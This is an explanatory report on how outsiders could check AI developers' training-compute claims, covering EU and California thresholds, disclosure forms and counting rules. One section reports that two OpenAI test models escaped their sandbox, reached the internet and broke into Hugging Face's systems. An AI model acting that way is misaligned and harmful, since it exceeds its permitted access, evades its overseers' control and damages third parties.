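# What training-run disclosures would let outsiders independently verify compute claims

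## What a training-compute claim says and why it needs checking

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Researchers use training compute to compare the sizes of training runs, and the European Union and California attach legal duties to models above certain totals. Most leading developers keep their totals secret for competitive reasons.

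On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less. He thinks outsiders generally overestimate what Anthropic spends on training, according to IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He gave no total for any single model. His only detail about the counting method came in a follow-up post, noted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, which confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training.

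Four days earlier, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, had said that leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOP of training compute. He was arguing against a proposed safety rule for models above 10^25 FLOP, saying it would cover developers far behind the leaders. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* only paraphrases the remark, so his exact wording is uncertain.

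The two figures are at least a factor of ten apart, yet both could be true. Suppose Anthropic released ten models in 2026 and trained six of them with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and four with 10^27. McCandlish's "most" would hold, and so would Sacks's remark about the leaders. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads McCandlish's statement in roughly this way, as leaving room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. McCandlish also spoke only of released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts that Anthropic published the same day, which include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. Sacks may also have had other companies' models in mind. Or he may be wrong, by a factor of eleven if the best Claude model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and by a factor of fifty if it took 2 × 10^25. Outsiders cannot tell which of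 these readings is right from anything either man has published.

### Where the operations come from

A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine what text it produces. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the computer predicts the next token, compares the prediction with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each repetition takes many multiplications and additions, so the total grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any one token, and the amount of arithmetic depends more on these than on the full count.

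Developers run this arithmetic on AI chips, processors that specialise in many simultaneous multiplications. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which people often confuse with total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one H100 would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 25,000 would take 46 days at peak speed, or nearly four months at a more realistic 40% of peak.

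"16-bit" refers to the number format, which sets the precision with which a chip stores and multiplies numbers. Training often uses a 16-bit format called BF16 or an 8-bit one called FP8. Lower precision allows faster arithmetic. Nesov puts the usual speedup from BF16 to FP8 at a factor of two, and at 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Someone who estimates training compute from which chips a developer used and for how long, without knowing the format, can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

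In pre-training, a model learns from a vast body of text by predicting tokens, and developers track its progress by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, which is how the model learns to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A claim about "training" may cover pre-training alone or both stages, and the difference can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

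### Why the number matters

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. These developers must make certain safety disclosures to the state, and the National Law Review notes that the most demanding duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

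Legislators chose compute largely because the alternatives looked worse. A threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should track the risk the legislator is worried about. LawAI, a legal research group, argued in comments to California that compute meets those criteria best, though imperfectly. The state's own expert group similarly said that compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

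A developer can measure its own training compute quite well because it owns the logs, but other people mostly cannot verify the result. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

How sensible a threshold is also depends on the size of real training runs. If leading models take 10^27 FLOP, a rule starting at 10^25 covers models trained with a hundredth as much compute, and Sacks's concern about small developers is fair. If some of the best models take 5 × 10^25, the same rule starts at a fifth of their compute, and a rule starting at 10^26 doesn't cover them. McCandlish drew this second conclusion. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

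People disagree about what drives AI progress. McCandlish holds that many recent gains came from better algorithms, that more compute contributed less than people assume, and that progress could speed up without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the research. If so, compute is a poor and worsening proxy for capability. Outsiders would need compute totals to test this idea. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pre-training loss for successive models, which falls steadily over time. Because the chart plots loss against time, a fall between two dates could come from a bigger run, a better method or both. Knowing the compute behind each point would let a reader begin to separate the two.

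The same uncertainty affects proposals for international agreements that would limit AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN saw McCandlish's figure as a problem for these proposals, because if frontier training fits on smaller clusters, a monitor who watches only the large ones will miss it. Nesov was less alarmed. He argued that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods get about three times as much out of each operation, another developer would still need around 10^26 FLOP to match it. All the inputs to that calculation are guesses, and a published total for Fable 5.0 would replace the most important one.

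### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what effect a compute threshold had. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment), reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in triggered no disclosure rule in California and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

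McCandlish argues that the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on 10^26 FLOP alone. That is possible, because SB 53 covers only frontier models, and legislators had deliberately narrowed the bill to exclude models below that threshold. But there are at least two other explanations. The "reporting threshold" in the state's reply may well refer to the severity of the incident rather than FLOP. SB 53 is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, and a break-in that exposes data can be grave without coming near that. The other explanation is timing. OpenAI responded by asking California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that it saw the gap there.

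California published a review of its AI safety rules on 18 November. The three main recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) are:

- baseline standards set by the state, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting, with a power to order an emergency shutdown
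- a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors

None of them moves the compute threshold, though the first two would address the timing and severity explanations fairly directly. This is only weak evidence against McCandlish, because the Department of Technology is responsible for revising the definitions, and its review comes later. Still, we have only his word for the threshold's role. He also conceded that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so neither he nor anyone else outside OpenAI would know whether the two models fell below 10^26 FLOP unless OpenAI or the state told them.

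The question may soon matter in practice. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the review's recommendations.

### At-least and at-most claims

McCandlish made an at-most claim, which is a claim that training used no more than a stated amount of compute. A developer makes the same kind of claim whenever it tells a regulator that its model falls below a compute threshold. To show that it belongs among the leaders, a company might instead make an at-least claim, such as telling customers that it trained a model with at least 10^27 FLOP.

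At-least and at-most claims need different evidence. One car's odometer can prove that a driver covered at least 10,000 kilometres last year, but it can't prove that she covered at most 10,000, because she may have driven a second car. Similarly, a developer can support an at-least claim by showing enough work to reach the figure, since any undisclosed work would only add to the total. But undisclosed work could make an at-most claim false. The developer might have used another cluster, or left an earlier stage of training out of the published total. To prove an at-most claim, it therefore has to account for everything its chips did, or at least everything that could have gone into the model.

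Legal thresholds also give developers a reason to make at-most claims, since a developer that used slightly more than 10^26 FLOP can avoid legal duties by reporting slightly less. Anthropic's motives in December were more mixed. McCandlish said that disclosure had competitive drawbacks, and that a 10^25 threshold might burden Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But a low figure supports the change in the law that Anthropic had been requesting, and it advertises the company's efficiency a couple of weeks after its stock-market debut. Although none of this suggests that the figure is false, a careful reader would want stronger evidence than a post on X.

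### How strong a check can be

The weakest useful check is for an outsider to make an independent estimate of the total from public clues and compare it with the claim. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, roughly what 50,000 H100 chips could supply. After McCandlish's statement, he changed his estimate to BF16 instead of FP8, about 25,000 chips' worth of computing, and perhaps 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion. The revision is sensible, but the new estimate can't be used to test the claim because it is now based on that claim. Estimates like these can be off by several times, so outsiders can use them to spot a claim that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but not to decide whether a model used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

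A consistency test requires more of the developer, which must publish several figures linked by arithmetic, such as active parameters, training tokens, chips and hours, so that outsiders can check whether they agree. This catches honest mistakes and careless inventions, but not a developer that works out a matching set of false figures before publishing. Outsiders cannot apply this test to Anthropic's statement, because it gives an upper bound on unnamed models and they have nothing to compare that with.

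The most demanding check must work even if the developer lies, so it needs evidence that would be hard for the developer to fake. Examples include an auditor's access to the full compute records, a repeat of randomly chosen parts of the training run, and measurements taken at the chips and their power supply. If the claim is that training used at most a certain amount of compute, the evidence must also cover chips the developer might not disclose.

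How much checking a compute claim needs depends on who is using it. A historian of technology can use a rough estimate, but a regulator deciding whether a company owes it a report has to allow for the company's interest in the answer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies gain the power to verify it. Little of that verification applies to compute. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). California has since enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry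 of AI auditors. The governor's office describes both as tools for checking safety and legal compliance, and mentions no duty to open compute records to the auditors.

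## What labs report now, to whom, and what they withhold

Developers already record most of the figures that an outsider would need to check a compute claim. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the market to document how much computing, time and energy the training took. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, provides a template for this documentation called the *Model Documentation Form*. The form is the best guide to what companies have on file, but almost none of the information it covers reaches the public.

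### The EU's form

The form has tick-boxes for three audiences but none for the public. The three are the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, and downstream firms (which build products on someone else's model).

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures, e.g. 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
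| Hardware used | Days of use for each type of chip, at least one significant figure | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duration | Days, at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months | Nothing |
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Size of the training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
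| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures, in megawatt-hours | Same | Nothing |
| Compute to run the finished model on a set task | At least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |

The AI Office gets compute figures to two significant figures, which is usually enough to tell which side of a threshold a model falls on, unless it is very close to the line. National authorities get much less precise figures, since an entry of 10^25 could mean 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or several times that. Downstream firms get only a range for total parameters, and the top range, "more than 1 trillion", is little help with the largest models.

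Even the AI Office would have to estimate a model's active parameters, which matter more for compute than total parameters, because the form has a field only for the total. If a developer reports the compute for generating 100,000 tokens in the last row of the table, the Office can divide that figure by 200,000 to get an approximate count. This works because running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

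The data field has a similar gap. It covers the size of the dataset, so a developer that trained on the same 15 trillion tokens twice could enter 15 trillion, although its chips processed 30 trillion. The developer may choose to give the number of passes in a separate description of the training process. There is also no field for the number format, so the Office can't calculate a reliable total from chip-days alone.

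A number given to two significant figures may still be inaccurate, because a developer is allowed to estimate its compute instead of measuring it. If the Commission hasn't set a method, the developer describes its own. Separate Commission guidelines cover which operations count. For energy, the developer can enter "N/A" if its cloud or chip supplier hasn't provided the necessary information.

### How the AI Office gets the figures

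Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a signatory prepares the documentation when it releases a model but gives parts of it to the AI Office only on request. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what it strictly needs. Confidentiality rules protect whatever it receives. The Code only encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish some of the information.

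Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of knowing that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The notification amounts to a claim that the model used, or will use, at least that much compute. A developer that believes its model is below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the AI Office would need another reason to suspect that the model had passed it.

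The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines cover incorrect or misleading answers as well as refusals. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that lies risks a fine only if someone discovers the lie, and the Code does not require an outside auditor to sign the form. It does require companies to keep old versions of the form for ten years after release, so an investigator in 2030 could compare what a company wrote in 2026 with other evidence.

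When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to document training compute under the Act, but they don't have to use the Code's form or report to the precision it specifies.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers it covers, but the report that a frontier developer must publish with each new model doesn't have to include the number of operations used to train it. The report must include such details as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks inspired by California's, according to Ziosi, and New York's also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as 机器之心 notes. These frameworks probably don't require developers to publish the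 number of operations either.

Each developer therefore decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. If it decides it hasn't, it files nothing, and the state has no document to check. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the law, but would first need a reason to think an unreported model was above the threshold. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban wouldn't obviously cover a false compute total.

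A published frontier-model report is weak evidence that a company used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, because companies may publish the same report for smaller models, as a courtesy or to be safe.

Developers disclose slightly more about training data than about compute. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that California and the EU both require public summaries of a model's training data. A token count would be half of what an outsider needs to calculate total training compute, but California lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, and the EU's template uses very wide bands for the quantity of text. Compliance appears uneven. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes a review of five EU summaries, most of them from small open-source teams. Four passed, and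 Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

### What developers publish by choice

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come with the best public figures. Anyone with the files can count the parameters, and some developers disclose much more. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta published the parameter count, the number of training tokens (more than 15 trillion), the chip-hours (about 31 million on H100s) and the total compute (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP). Outsiders can check these figures against each other.

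Other releases are only partly open. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model's total and active parameters and its training time, 2.1 million H100-hours, but describes the data only as "trillions of tokens". The hours are still enough to calculate an upper limit on training compute. At the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the limit is about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Using an 8-bit format would double it to 1.5 × 10^25 and put it over the threshold.

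For closed models, the main public document is the system card, a long report on safety tests and capabilities that a lab releases with the model. Readers who go to one for training compute usually come away with nothing. The research group Epoch AI showed in 2025 what this leaves outsiders to work with. It listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP and noted how it arrived at each figure:

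- It marked only one total, for Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer. (Meta had in fact stated the Llama total too, but Epoch calculated that one itself.)
- It calculated seven from parameters and dataset size, including Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.
- For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on comments that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which gave a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26.
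- For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure at all and judged only that they had probably passed 10^25.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI companies disclose, also found in December 2025 that training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though part of that fall may be due to changes in the index's questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, but IBM isn't racing to build the strongest model and has less to lose by disclosing.

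By late 2026, disclosure at the frontier had got worse. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* plots Epoch's figures, using colour to show whether the developer reported a model's total or Epoch estimated it. "Notable" models include those that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had more than a million monthly users. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) point out in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, their 7 December appeal for disclosure, that most of the dots are estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

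A bigger problem is that half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers cannot estimate their compute even roughly, according to Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. Most of the missing models are frontier models. On a separate timeline of the leading models, none has a company-reported figure, and almost all of those from the past year have no estimate. Outsiders therefore know more about the compute behind the models of 2023 than about the compute behind the models people use today.

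### Anthropic's compute shares

The leading labs have recently begun to publish other internal figures, some of which resemble compute disclosures. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

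These percentages are shares of an unpublished total, so a company with 100,000 chips and a company with a million could both report 6%. The snapshot also covers only one week, while a large training run can last for months, and it doesn't give figures for individual models. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research generally needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to effort either.

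Outsiders can try to estimate the missing total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity available to five leading developers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went on H100s at $2.50 an hour, running at 40% of peak speed, it would buy nearly 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^26 would use less than 2% of this, and a run of 10^27 about 17%. Anthropic could easily have afforded either, so outsiders can't determine from its spending which it ran.

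Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That may be right, but the company has published the result of a calculation without the inputs. It does plan to let outside evaluators monitor these metrics from inside the company.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses, with the chip-hours for every workload and details such as the type of chip and the model involved. The public would still see percentages, but an auditor could check them against the database. The database could also support a claim about a single training run, because it would record what the company's other chips were doing.

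### The loss curves

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pre-training losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic replied with its own on 4 December. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss using text the model hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p). A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

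By this formula, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, and the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased November model to 48%. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, which would be 79%. These losses aren't comparable across companies, so they don't show that Anthropic is far ahead. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores also vary with the training data and with how a model splits text into tokens.

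Estimating total compute from a loss is even harder. With a fixed method, more compute gives a lower loss, and a lab that has measured this relationship can estimate one from the other. Outsiders don't know the relationship, and it changes whenever the method improves. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would make it useful for checking compute claims.

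The most striking feature of OpenAI's chart is a bend in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. As with Anthropic's curve, the cause could be larger runs, better methods or both, and readers can't tell which without the missing axis. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend could be an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it. Readers can learn very little from the curve about whether OpenAI's latest model took 10^26 FLOP or 10^27.

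Loss also doesn't reflect training done after pre-training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, and their scores rise too. Reinforcement learning presumably accounts for much of these gains, but the loss curve would look the same however much compute it used. Since California counts reinforcement learning towards its compute threshold, a loss figure can't show that a model stayed below it.

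### Would disclosure help rivals?

OpenAI set the pattern for secrecy in March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The competitive argument is reasonable for some figures but fairly weak for others.

Disclosing active parameters and training tokens would help a rival most. A competitor could copy the balance between them without paying for the experiments that found it. Active parameters also largely determine what a model costs to run, so a competitor, or a big customer negotiating a discount, could use them to estimate the developer's profit margin. From the token count, a competitor could roughly guess how much good data the company has collected or generated.

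The compute total reveals less because many combinations of model size and training data produce the same figure. A total of 10^26 FLOP could come from 200 billion active parameters and about 80 trillion tokens, or from a trillion active parameters and about 17 trillion tokens. A surprisingly low total for a strong model would still show rivals that a more efficient method exists and is worth looking for. But McCandlish has already told Anthropic's rivals this, and an exact figure would add little.

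Chip-hours mostly reveal cost. Combined with total training compute, they also show how well a company's engineers keep its chips busy. That is mildly sensitive, though OpenAI published the hours for gpt-oss. Energy use reveals little about methods. The duration of a run is sensitive mainly before release, when it would help a rival guess the date.

OpenAI's release of loss curves has weakened the case for keeping training compute secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the release gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. A lab could fairly answer that rivals can do little with a loss measured on private text, whereas FLOP counts are largely comparable across labs. That defence is reasonable for a model released last month but weak for GPT-4, whose total training compute OpenAI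 could surely publish now with almost no competitive harm.

The figures that are safest to publish are also the hardest to check. Checking whether a compute total is consistent requires either the parameter and token counts or the number of chips, hours and utilization, and labs have the most reason to protect the parameter and token counts. A sensible compromise would be to publish the total and the chip-hours, and show the rest to a regulator or an auditor in confidence. In principle, the EU's form already provides for the confidential disclosures.

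Ritchie is probably right that companies could publish their totals "by the end of the day", since they already need them for regulators. But Kevin Lacker, a reader of her article, objected that companies report FLOP in different ways, so their figures wouldn't be consistent. He has a point, and it also applies to the totals in regulators' files. For instance, one company may count its failed attempts while another leaves them out.

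## Deciding which operations the total must include

Suppose two engineers at the same company add up the training compute for the same model. One counts only pre-training. The other also counts reinforcement learning and generating practice material, and gets a total 50% higher. Both totals are correct, but they use different counting boundaries, the rules for which stages, runs and helper models a total includes. An outsider who finds that two figures disagree needs to know both boundaries to tell whether a figure is false or the two were counted differently.

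### The European Commission's rules

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) probably contains the most detailed official rules on what to include. The rules cover how to count compute towards the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

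The table below groups the annex's examples. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generated. A teacher is a model whose outputs help train another model. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

| Choice | Counted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages | Anything that directly adjusts the model's parameters, including pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
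| Synthetic data | Generating data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer then discards | Generating publicly accessible data |
| Helper models | Running a teacher to generate private training data | Training the teacher or a reward model |
| Reused models | Training of any existing parameters built into the new model | Nothing |
| Research | Nothing | Exploratory projects and failed experiments in generating data |
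| Arithmetic | Every operation equally, whatever its number format | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission expects the list of exclusions to change as technology does. So far, its download page has only the version dated 18 July 2025.

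Developers may estimate their compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Any reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves some doubt about whether the model crossed the threshold, even though the total is given to two significant figures. The tolerance is meant to cover real uncertainty, such as in estimates made before training ends. Developers may not deliberately report the low end, and they must document their assumptions.

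Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. Oddly, a developer's secrecy can therefore lower the threshold for its customers. A company that modifies a model known to have taken 10^26 FLOP becomes a provider if it uses 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it may become one at a tenth of that if the original total is secret.

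### Pre-training and the later stages

Counting the stages after pre-training used to change the total very little. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the study estimates that the later stages took about 20% of the total. The leading labs don't publish their current shares, which may be much higher.

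For reinforcement learning, a total that includes the updates to the model's parameters but not the model's attempts at the tasks can omit most of the computation.

Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. To choose each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on that move, which adjusted the program's parameters, took only about 10^11 FLOP, or about 0.2% of the compute.

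They would count the search. They include a doubtful computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's positions meet the second criterion because they came from the program's own play at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The Commission's annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule supports the same conclusion, since the attempts clearly contribute to what the model can do.

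Epoch AI's *Estimation* includes pre-training in the main total and puts fine-tuning in a separate column. Training counts as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it is clearly a distinct phase that starts from a pre-trained model. Reinforcement learning usually meets the second condition. Epoch's main figure for a model can therefore be well below the figure its developer must report to the Commission, even if both are correct.

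The date of the total also matters, because the Commission treats a company's later work on its own model as part of the same model and expects developers to keep monitoring compute after release. A model released after training with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the EU's threshold months later through further training.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data can add compute in up to three ways: training the model that writes it, running that model, and training the new model on the result. Everyone counts training the new model, and the main dispute is over whether to count running the model that writes the data.

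The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including examples the developer rejects. If a model generates 100 examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute because a developer can store the data and reuse it for other models, as it can with human-written text. They also point out that the compute per kept example depends on how many others the developer discarded. But they concede that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

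The Commission's rule seems better to me as a measure of what went into the model, but harder for an outsider to check. Even with the whole dataset, nobody could tell how many drafts the developer had rejected. The developer may not know how much compute was used to generate the data if it bought the data from another company. Oddly, the exemption for public data also lets a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic dataset, without changing the model.

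Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Under the Commission's rules, a student that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the threshold even if its teacher took 2 × 10^26. This avoids counting the same operations again for every student, and a teacher on the EU market has to meet the threshold rules itself. But the student's total becomes a poor guide to its abilities, because many of them came from the teacher.

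Some helper models hardly affect the total. Erben and colleagues work through the example of Tülu 405B, for which the research institute AllenAI published its training method:

1. AllenAI collected prompts and had several models answer them, including the model in training.
2. Another model, such as GPT-4o, scored the answers, and AllenAI paired better answers with worse ones.
3. A frozen copy of the model calculated how likely it was to give each answer.
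4. Training then pushed the model towards the better answers, using the frozen copy's figures as a reference.

Erben and colleagues leave the first two steps out of the total because other developers could reuse the prompts, answers and scores. They count the third because the frozen copy's figures are useful only for this model. Steps three and four together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used for the underlying model, and the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

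Because of cases like this, they suggest exempting developers from detailed tracking of work that adds up to less than 20% of the total. That seems too generous near a threshold, since a developer that tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.06 × 10^25. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows approximations only if they change the total by less than 5%.

### Reused base models

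AllenAI built Tülu 405B by further training Llama 3.1 405B, so a total for AllenAI's own work would leave out nearly all the compute behind the model. The Commission and Epoch both include the base model's compute. That is easy when the original developer has published a total, as Meta did, but a company that builds on a model whose total is secret can't give a reliable figure for its own model.

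How to count compute for combined models is more contentious. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, then builds them into one larger model that uses only some of them for any one token. The Commission's rules count the training of all the combined parameters, so the total is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10^25. They argue that such a model mostly draws on abilities its components already had, but admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. If the developer blends the models' parameters into a single set, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute of each model, counting any shared base model once. The Frontier Model Forum counts all the components if the developer trains them further as a single model, but treats them as different models if they only work side by side, like a chatbot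 and a safety filter.

### Failed runs and experiments

Most of the published rules leave out failed runs. The Commission excludes compute that improved the model only through what people learned from it, and the Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions and branches. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* similarly defines the total as the operations needed to train the final version of a system.

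*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) takes the opposite view, and its first principle is to count everything a project spent. The better rule depends on the purpose. A legal threshold uses compute as a rough guide to a model's capabilities, so it has reason to exclude failed runs, which leave nothing in the model's parameters. But someone estimating what a rival would need to build a similar model should include the experiments, because the rival would probably have to run many of its own.

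An interrupted run may contribute only part of its computation to the final model. If training goes wrong and engineers return to a copy saved a week earlier, they discard the week of training that followed it. A total based on chip-hours will include that week unless someone subtracts it.

### Number formats and other details of arithmetic

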